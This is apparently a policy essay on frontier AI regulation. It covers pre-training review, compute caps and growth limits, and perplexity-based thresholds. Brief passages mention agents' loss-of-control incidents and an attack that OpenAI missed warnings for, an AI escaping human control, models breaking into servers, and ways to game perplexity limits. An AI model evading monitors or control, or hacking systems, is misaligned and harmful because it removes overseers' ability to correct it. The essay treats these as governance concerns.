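No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get approval before it trains a frontier model.

The best-known attempt to regulate what developers do before training was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It initially covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of the plan, publish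 a redacted version, and send a copy to the state's attorney general. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

But SB 1047 would not have required anyone to approve the plan, so a developer could have submitted it and started training the same day. If the plan was inadequate, the attorney general could have sued. The bill would therefore have imposed duties before training but left the independent check until later. One of Newsom's objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

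The laws that followed rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The Decoder describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures, all of which Anthropic supported. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* how it meets its duties under SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The risk assessments in that document cover released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight, but they mostly don't cover models still in training.

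The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will meet them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could have such a risk. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training begins, though they don't have to wait for a reply.

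Since August 2025 the Act has also required frontier developers to have a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. In that framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this promise is voluntary.

In the United States, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 now provides for a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, which would not stop anyone from training them.

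### Too few reviewers

One practical objection is that hardly anyone could do the work. In 2024 METR announced $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. One threshold in Anthropic's June framework is $1 billion a year in AI research spending by a developer, nearly 60 times that amount. METR and Redwood could spare one researcher each for the summer pilot.

A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is serious but that money could fix much of it. Apollo's six people will spend four months on one kind of risk, or 24 person-months. Suppose a full review needed five teams of that size, and six developers each needed three reviews a year. That would take 2,160 person-months a year, or 180 full-time staff. Mathur reported that Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. At an assumed $500,000 per person, the review system would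 cost $90 million a year, less than a tenth of the cost of a single $1 billion training run.

Recruiting reviewers would be harder than funding them. The best candidates often have offers from developers, and long waiting periods before a change of job would deter some of them from reviewing. Reuters reported that developers, for their part, fear evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. If a government made review mandatory now, it would probably get either long queues or superficial checks, so it would make sense to begin with only the few largest training runs.

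### Reviewers who depend on the reviewed

Outside reviewers rely on employees to tell them where to look, but employees may not speak up if they fear dismissal. In October 2026, a dispute arose at OpenAI over its dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up.

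OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company wrote that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to outside assessors. OpenAI signed the four agreements the following month, so Balesni's fear that it would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR did not come true.

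Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the dispute is a problem for independent review either way. If the researchers are right, a developer can punish the people that reviewers most need to hear from. If OpenAI is right, even experienced staff who worked closely with outsiders broke the rules on what they could share, and more cautious colleagues may decide to share nothing. A law could address both problems by protecting anything an employee tells an accredited reviewer and requiring the reviewer to keep trade secrets. Voluntary agreements can't give that protection, because the company that signs them is also the employer.

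Reviewers may also soften their conclusions to keep the access a company grants them. According to thezvi, Balesni recalled seeing external auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements to what they could examine. Reviewers would have much less to lose by being blunt if an agency assigned them and the law guaranteed their access.

### The power to block

Giving an agency control solves that problem but creates a powerful agency. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts his view that the regulator becomes the single point of failure. Officials could favour one company, punish another for its politics, or demand a say in what models tell their users.

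The danger is greatest when the criteria are secret or vague. "Unacceptable risk" could mean almost anything, and a developer that doesn't know the test can't prepare for it or prove that an official applied it unfairly. A good law would require the agency to publish its criteria in advance and give written reasons for its decisions, and would let developers appeal in court. Some details about weapons or security holes would have to stay confidential, so a judge might need to read them in private.

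A regulator can also be too weak. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill in 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged it not clearly better than no law at all, given how much state law it would have overridden. One criticism was that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. With a bar that high, a review before training would be a formality. Amodei has since written that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed.

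Governments already have power over AI developers. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Whatever the merits of these cases, a developer can hardly predict what a court will require. Published rules and a deadline could make the state's power less arbitrary.

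*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a more cautious start. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that people could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Among other things, they recommend giving the government more insight into automated AI research and more expertise to understand it. An agency would need both before it could run a competent review, so supporters of mandatory approval can agree with much of this as a first stage, though they would disagree with Fist, Khan and colleagues about how long that stage should last.

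Le Pogam also complains that large companies with plenty of lawyers will write the rules and keep everyone else out. This concern has some merit, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, and a standard they write may well resemble what they already do. A government could let the companies contribute technical knowledge while leaving the final decision to people who don't work for them.

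High thresholds would protect most small firms. Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with no revenue that spent $900 million a year on AI research would be exempt even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This helps newcomers, but it could also exempt developers of dangerous models, since a developer's lack of profit doesn't make its model any safer. Whether a review is required before training should therefore depend more on the planned run than on the company's finances. If the cost of the review would keep a small developer out, the government could pay for it.

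## What a limit on compute growth is and the case for it

A review determines whether one training run may go ahead, while a compute-growth limit also applies to every run after it. OpenAI suggested such a limit in 2023 but gave no rate or starting point. If the limit allowed compute to double each year, a developer whose largest run this year used 5×10²⁶ FLOP could use up to 10²⁷ next year and 2×10²⁷ the year after.

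### Four measures that people confuse

A reporting threshold requires developers to tell an agency about any model that takes more than a certain amount of compute, but does not stop them from carrying on. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, worked this way. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that developers report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with good-faith estimates every quarter and later supplying figures with cryptographic proof.

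A compute cap is a fixed ceiling on one training run. Below it, a developer may train as many models as it likes. A developer could get around the cap by splitting a large model's training into several small runs, or by having a small model learn from a large one's answers. Aguirre therefore counts all the compute that went into a model, including preparing its data, later fine-tuning and training any larger model it learned from. He also wants to limit how fast a finished system can work by capping its processing speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he roughly equates to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

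A temporary pause stops certain training runs until a set date or until the developer meets a condition. It requires measuring compute only if it is limited to runs above a certain size. Anthropic's current delay covers the pre-training of one model. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

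A compute-growth limit always allows a developer to train a larger model than before, but it caps the increase at a set factor. The limit could apply to a company's largest training run or to its total compute for research and development. Counting the total would cover experiments too, but someone would have to sort the compute by purpose. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that safety research is harder to tell from capability research than training is from serving customers. If the limit exempted safety research, developers would probably relabel some capability research as safety research.

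The effect of a limit also depends on its starting point. If each company may double its own previous compute use, the leader keeps its lead, and every company has a reason to finish an enormous training run just before the rule begins. A common ceiling that doubles each year avoids both problems, and smaller companies can reach it as fast as they can afford to.

The table shows the largest training run each measure would allow a developer that starts at 5×10²⁶ FLOP and would otherwise make its runs five times larger each year. For the pause, it assumes the developer keeps adding chips at the old rate.

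| Measure | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5×10²⁷ | 1.3×10²⁸ | 6.3×10²⁸ |
| One-year pause on larger runs | 5×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁸ | 6.3×10²⁸ |
| Growth limit of twofold a year | 10²⁷ | 2×10²⁷ | 4×10²⁷ |
| Cap at 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

### The levels in published proposals

Almost all the detailed proposals are for caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) also set caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the levels in all four proposals and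 is the source of the figures for Miotti and Al Ramiah below.

| Proposal | Prohibited | Allowed only with a licence or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running a system above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Training systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, whatever their compute; computing on clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |
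| Miotti and colleagues | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP; speeds above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | No level given |

Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's 10²⁵ FLOP level as licensing, but his own text asks only for reports and registration above it.

The strictest and loosest ceilings for training differ by a factor of 1,000. Aguirre set his above what any model of early 2025 had needed, because he mainly wants the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about half the compute he would allow. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Their limit would have prohibited GPT-4 and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Under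 their treaty, people could still use existing AI models, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Earlier proposals vary even more. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One proposal, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

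Most of these levels can change. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Miotti and Akash Wasil had earlier suggested a yearly meeting in Geneva to review a threshold. If such a meeting doubled a cap every year, the cap would be a compute-growth limit, but no proposal in the table commits to such a rate.

The AI companies' latest proposals focus on capability. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits set by perplexity and other measurements, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He did not name a first limit or a date. Eight days later, Amodei said a law could either restrict the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable or forbid them to train models beyond set levels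 of capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second option, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. One reason to prefer it is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### How much a limit would slow effective compute

A limit on physical compute leaves developers free to find more efficient training methods. If physical compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e, effective compute (the two multiplied together) grows by g × e. The time it takes to rise a thousandfold is

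t = ln(1,000) / ln(g × e)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and rises a thousandfold in about 2.6 years. The table shows how long the same rise takes under different assumptions.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 6× a year | Efficiency grows 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
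| 5× | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 2× | 3.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

With threefold gains in efficiency, limiting physical growth to twofold delays the thousandfold rise by about 16 months. The delay falls to nine months with sixfold gains and to less than three months with sixtyfold gains.

Epoch AI's estimate that physical compute grows fivefold a year describes a past trend, and the recent part is hard to check. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 include no run of that size. Developers may have kept such runs secret, or growth may have slowed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending into compute. These forecasts imply that the company's compute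 growth will slow from about 2028 even without a limit.

The efficiency figure is much less certain. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A discovery like that would be equivalent to nearly three years of compute growth under a twofold limit.

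This is also why a fixed cap doesn't stop capability from growing. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at Scher and colleagues' ceiling would be as effective in 6.3 years as a run at Aguirre's ceiling is today. Scher and colleagues' treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think a long halt would fail without them.

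On the other hand, the table may understate what a limit would do, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better training methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress in these methods depends on that compute, so if research compute takes twice as long to double, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people, also takes twice as long to double. Under a twofold limit, physical compute would double every 12 months instead of roughly every five, and in their model efficiency gains would slow by the same proportion. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would then take 5.9 years, two years longer than in the first column of the table.

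That bonus depends on the limit covering experiments, because otherwise researchers could keep testing ideas as fast as before. It also depends on compute being what holds research back. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a burst of progress from AI systems doing the research themselves. They wrote before OpenAI reported that its agents were doing more research work than its staff.

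Their evidence is modest too. They tested one implication of their theory on two families of AI models, and call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive. They also assume that the length of tasks AI can do has grown at a constant rate, doubling every seven months. In January 2026 METR, which produces those measurements, reported that task length had doubled about every three months since 2024.

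### Smaller steps between models

One argument for a growth limit is that lessons from one model are more likely to apply to the next if the next isn't very different.

Suppose a developer trains one flagship model a year and efficiency grows threefold each year. Without a limit, each model has 15 times the effective compute of the last. If a limit lets training compute only double each year, each model has six times as much. Reviewers who test at every doubling of effective compute would then have about four and a half months between tests instead of three. Charlie Snell and colleagues predicted some abilities in models with up to four times the compute. Under the limit, their method would give about nine months' warning instead of six.

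But the limit doesn't guarantee small steps. If the developer responds by training a flagship every 18 months, each one will again have almost 15 times the effective compute of its predecessor. People would have more time to study each model, but the next one would be just as unfamiliar. To keep the steps small, a rule would also have to restrict how far a new run can exceed the largest model reviewers have examined.

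### Counting chips

Compute is easier to regulate than most things that go into an AI model. Scholefield and colleagues repeat a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and engineers can calculate how much a given number of chips can do in a month. Ideas also go into a model, but they can't be detected, withheld or measured in these ways.

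Chip supply is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory the processors need. A government that wants to know who has the chips can start with the sales records of a few companies. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

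High limits are much easier to enforce than low ones. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Running at full capacity, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 28 hours to perform 10²⁴. Someone could break Scher and colleagues' cap in a building that looks like an ordinary office, so their treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. A growth limit that starts from today's largest runs wouldn't need such intrusive monitoring, at least within a country whose government can demand records. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would weaken this advantage over time.

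These arguments support a cap as much as a growth limit. A cap is easier to check in one respect, because an inspector only needs to know whether a training run exceeds it. To check a growth limit, she also needs an accurate figure for the previous year's compute, which may be secret. A reporting threshold would therefore be a sensible first step towards a growth limit.

### A schedule that people can plan around

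If everyone knew that the largest permitted training run would double each year, safety researchers would know roughly what scale their monitoring must handle in 2029, and a regulator could hire and write standards in time. Now they have to guess what several secretive companies will do.

Compute can grow a great deal in the time it takes to make a law. Aguirre notes that about three and a half years passed between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the Act taking effect. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises about 13,000-fold in that time. Even at sixfold a year, it rises about 530-fold, which is still hard for a legislature to keep up with.

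However, capability also depends on algorithms, so another discovery like the transformer would put developers years ahead of the schedule. A government could instead limit effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If it allowed sixfold growth a year, developers could double their physical compute in a year when efficiency tripled, but would have to hold it constant in a year when efficiency rose sixfold. Efficiency would then have to be measured every year, which would be contentious because current estimates differ by a factor of 20. The permitted number of chips would also become unpredictable, so the schedule would provide less certainty.

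Time to plan also helps only if people use it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. A growth limit slows capability progress without speeding up safety progress.

### The surplus after a pause

Supporters of gradual limits often worry that when a pause ends, developers could use all the chips made and ideas developed during it at once. This surplus is often called an "overhang".

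Suppose a pause makes the developer with one flagship a year skip a year, but its chips and methods keep improving at the usual rate. Its next model will have 15 × 15 = 225 times the effective compute of its last. Under a twofold growth limit, it would instead have trained two models in that time, each with six times the effective compute of the one before. Gan writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ends.

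Gan tests this worry in a mathematical model of an AI company whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, each month that a risky system exists adds danger, and so does each gain in capability.

In this model, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. The company spends the extra year with a relatively weak system, which adds little danger. Afterwards, it has more chips, so it moves faster through the stages at which its systems are most dangerous. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends the extra year with a dangerous system.

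So a surplus can reduce risk on Gan's assumptions. The most important is that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up after a pause could add risk. People who worry about a surplus believe this, and they have some support from the events of 2026, when OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the July attack. If capability had been rising several times faster, the agents could have become much more dangerous in those weeks. Gan's model can't settle the question, because its numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

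A growth limit also creates a surplus of chips. If the compute available for a run keeps growing fivefold a year while the permitted amount only doubles, the ratio of available to permitted compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The table shows this ratio.

| Years in force | Pause on larger runs | Growth limit of twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 125 | 16 |
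| 5 | 3,125 | 98 |

A growth limit builds up much less unused compute than a pause of the same length, but supporters usually want it to last much longer. After about 21 months, it has built up more than a one-year pause would. If a government then repealed the limit overnight, developers could make the jump it was meant to prevent. The limit has a clearer advantage with new training methods, because developers can use each one in that year's permitted run, whereas during a pause on all training the methods would also accumulate unused.

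The figures in the table are probably too high, since a company that can't use chips for training has less reason to buy them. But it may still buy them to serve customers, and could later switch many of them to training. Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al. would also restrict chip production, so that less of a surplus builds up. Without such a restriction, developers can use up a surplus only by increasing their training compute faster than the supply of chips grows, even if they start gradually.

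Companies don't have to spend the surplus compute from a pause on larger models. In Gan's model, compute quadruples during a one-year wait. A company that would have spent half its compute on capability research can then follow its original path a year late with only an eighth of its compute, and put the rest into safety research. It would need a rule to hold it to that path, because competitors would be tempted to use all their compute on capabilities. A growth limit after the pause would provide that rule, so the argument about surplus is a stronger objection to ending a pause abruptly than to pausing.

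## Whether compute is the right thing to limit

The case for a compute-growth limit assumes that limiting training compute also limits dangerous capability. Hardly anyone disputes that more training compute makes a model more capable if nothing else changes, but other things do change. If developers can get the same abilities from better methods, or by using more compute after training, a limit will slow them less than its supporters expect.

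In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger, older ones, and expected rules based on compute thresholds to fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI regulation, conceded in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They still thought it the best way to identify models that deserve a closer look, because a developer knows the figure before training, outsiders can check it, and only a few companies can afford to exceed a high threshold.

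### Ways around a limit on training compute

Any fixed compute threshold in a law goes out of date because training methods keep getting more efficient, by threefold to sixtyfold a year at the rates Barnett cites. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years with threefold annual gains, or in about seven months with sixtyfold gains. On the highest estimate, efficiency gains would also undo most of the delay from a twofold growth limit.

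Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of new training methods could come as soon as 2027. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay published on 22 November 2026, he describes giving open mathematical problems to successive models for more than a year. After one upgrade, the model began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research, where people have often missed simple ideas for years. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because this research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Experiments need compute, so a limit that covered them would still slow this kind of progress.

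Reinforcement learning is another way to improve a model without a larger pre-training run. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If so, a compute limit that allowed GPT-4.5 would also have allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model.

This loophole may be temporary, though. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training and 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase would raise it by 82%, and the one after that would make it 5.5 times as large. A growth limit would barely affect the early gains but would restrict further ones once reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training. Inspectors would also have trouble measuring the compute used for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that time generating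 attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers when observed at the chip level.

Developers and users can also add compute when they run a finished model, by letting it reason for longer or try the same problem many times. If a model breaks into a server in 5% of attempts and can tell when it has succeeded, 100 independent attempts give it a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once. A limit on training compute doesn't restrict this, so some proposals also cap the speed of a running system. Extra compute costs money each time the model is used, so it helps a company with a large data centre much more than a criminal with a few chips.

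Finally, a small model can learn from a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one). Training a freely available 30-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of worked solutions from a stronger model would therefore take about 7×10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A law could add the compute that went into the stronger model, as Aguirre proposes, but an inspector would first have to find out where the solutions came from.

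Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers catch up without advancing the frontier. Efficiency gains also help followers, but the leaders can combine them with all the compute the limit allows. A compute limit can therefore slow the most capable developers somewhat, but it is much worse at preventing others from gaining an ability that already exists. These objections weaken the case for a limit less for supporters who mainly fear a runaway at the frontier than for those who fear that terrorists will get last year's best model.

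Most of what has happened since 2024 strengthens Hooker's side. Both papers came out before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Since then, developers have also used AI to help develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. If he is right, a limit on compute alone would not address the main cause of the acceleration.

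Pachocki reads OpenAI's figures differently. He attributes the company's steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Both men are describing their own companies, and outsiders can't properly check either account. Pachocki's account gives more support to compute limits, but he also reports that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

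### Using compute as a first filter

Most of these objections don't defeat Heim and Koessler's defence, because they wanted to use compute only to choose which models get further scrutiny. Suppose developers train 1,000 large models in a year, and five of them are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. Reviewers then examine 20 models instead of 1,000 and miss one dangerous model. The threshold is useful even though compute is a poor measure of danger, provided that reviewers examine the 20 carefully and someone keeps lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

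A low threshold has the opposite problem, because it can cover harmless models. Hot Air complains that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, which it calculates is about 1% of what the real frontier now uses. Its figure for the frontier, about 10²⁷ FLOP, is twice the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, but the complaint still holds if the threshold is 2% of the frontier. If crossing the threshold only triggers a review, the developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary paperwork, but if crossing it is prohibited, nobody gets to use the model.

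The argument for using compute as a filter supports a reporting threshold or a trigger for pre-training review much better than it supports a growth limit. After a filter, a second, better test corrects the first one's errors. A growth limit relies on compute alone, so a developer with excellent safeguards has to wait as long as a careless one, and a dangerous model that took little compute goes ahead.

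A filter could also use relative performance instead of a fixed number of operations. Brundage and colleagues define frontier models as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it requires someone to measure performance, and compute was attractive in the first place because performance is hard to measure.

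### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, Pachocki's proposed yardstick, testers have a model read a passage it has not seen in training. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Here are invented figures for two models that have read the word "Water" and must predict the rest of a short sentence:

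| Next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| boils | 10% | 20% |
| at | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 25% | 50% |
| degrees | 80% | 90% |
| All four multiplied together | 1% | 5.4% |

Perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product (the fourth root because there are four tokens). Model A scores 3.16 and model B scores 2.07, where lower is better. Model A is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words, and model B among two. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.15 for A and 0.73 for B.

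Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's scores on its main test set, which is the company's internal code. He doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so the middle columns below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in this field. The typical probability is a geometric average.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities he describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
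| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, probably transformative |

OpenAI's models went from chatting to solving open problems in mathematics as their score rose from 37% to 47%. This is the best argument for watching perplexity, but it is also a good reason to be nervous about using it, because nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki stresses this himself. He doesn't know what will appear around 70% and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for it yet.

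He proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would stop at an agreed level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

Limiting perplexity instead of compute answers the objection that a compute limit ignores improvements in pre-training methods. A developer that discovers a more efficient method gets a lower perplexity from the same chips, so it reaches the limit sooner. This amounts to limiting the effective compute of pre-training, without anyone having to estimate how much the methods have improved. Perplexity is also one of the few measures of capability that developers can forecast before a large run.

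A perplexity limit would still face the other objections. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers greatly increases its capabilities without improving its perplexity. The same problem can arise with reinforcement learning and distillation, which may teach a model to break into servers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers held at a perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to focus on these methods, which is presumably why he wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

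Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* notes that a fair comparison needs the same test text and the same division into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with logarithms that add up to 600 for each. If one model divides the page into 600 tokens and the other into 500 longer ones, the first scores 1.00 and the second 1.20. Testers can remove this difference by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. The choice of text is a harder problem. Rivals can't see OpenAI's code, and even if they could, their models might do badly only because their training data lacked the company's in-house names and habits. A neutral body could keep a varied collection of secret texts and run the test itself.

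Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 23% of the remaining gap if the lowest possible score is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. With a scaling law like the invented one earlier (an exponent of 0.1), that improvement takes about 14 times as much effective compute in the first case and about 2,700 times as much in the second. Two equally spaced limits could therefore be very unequal steps, and Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to mean larger leaps in intelligence.

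Outside critics have raised some of the same problems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the laboratories' scores can't be directly compared, and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove accuracy. The DeepMind point matters less for this purpose, because the limit is meant to respond to abilities such as breaking into computers, and a model that sometimes states falsehoods may still be very good at that.

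Cheating could be the worst problem. Companies normally want a low perplexity, but under a limit they would want a high one. A developer could cut every probability its model gives by 10% and spread the difference across the whole vocabulary. This would raise the log-perplexity by about 0.1, for example from 0.70 to 0.80, without changing which word the model ranks first. Reviewers could look for such tricks only if they had access to the model itself, rather than just a score.

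### Thresholds with conditions

On 30 November, OpenAI turned Pachocki's idea into company policy. The company wants limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, in addition to sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

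OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or tools can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is a reasonable place to start because most other evidence in a safety case, including test results, depends on someone being able to see what the model is doing, and that is getting harder.

Neither the essay nor the statement gives a value for the first threshold or a way to enforce it. Reuters noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, observes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies and assigns no specific role to government. OpenAI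 accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, and people who want to launch a product are more likely to interpret them leniently.

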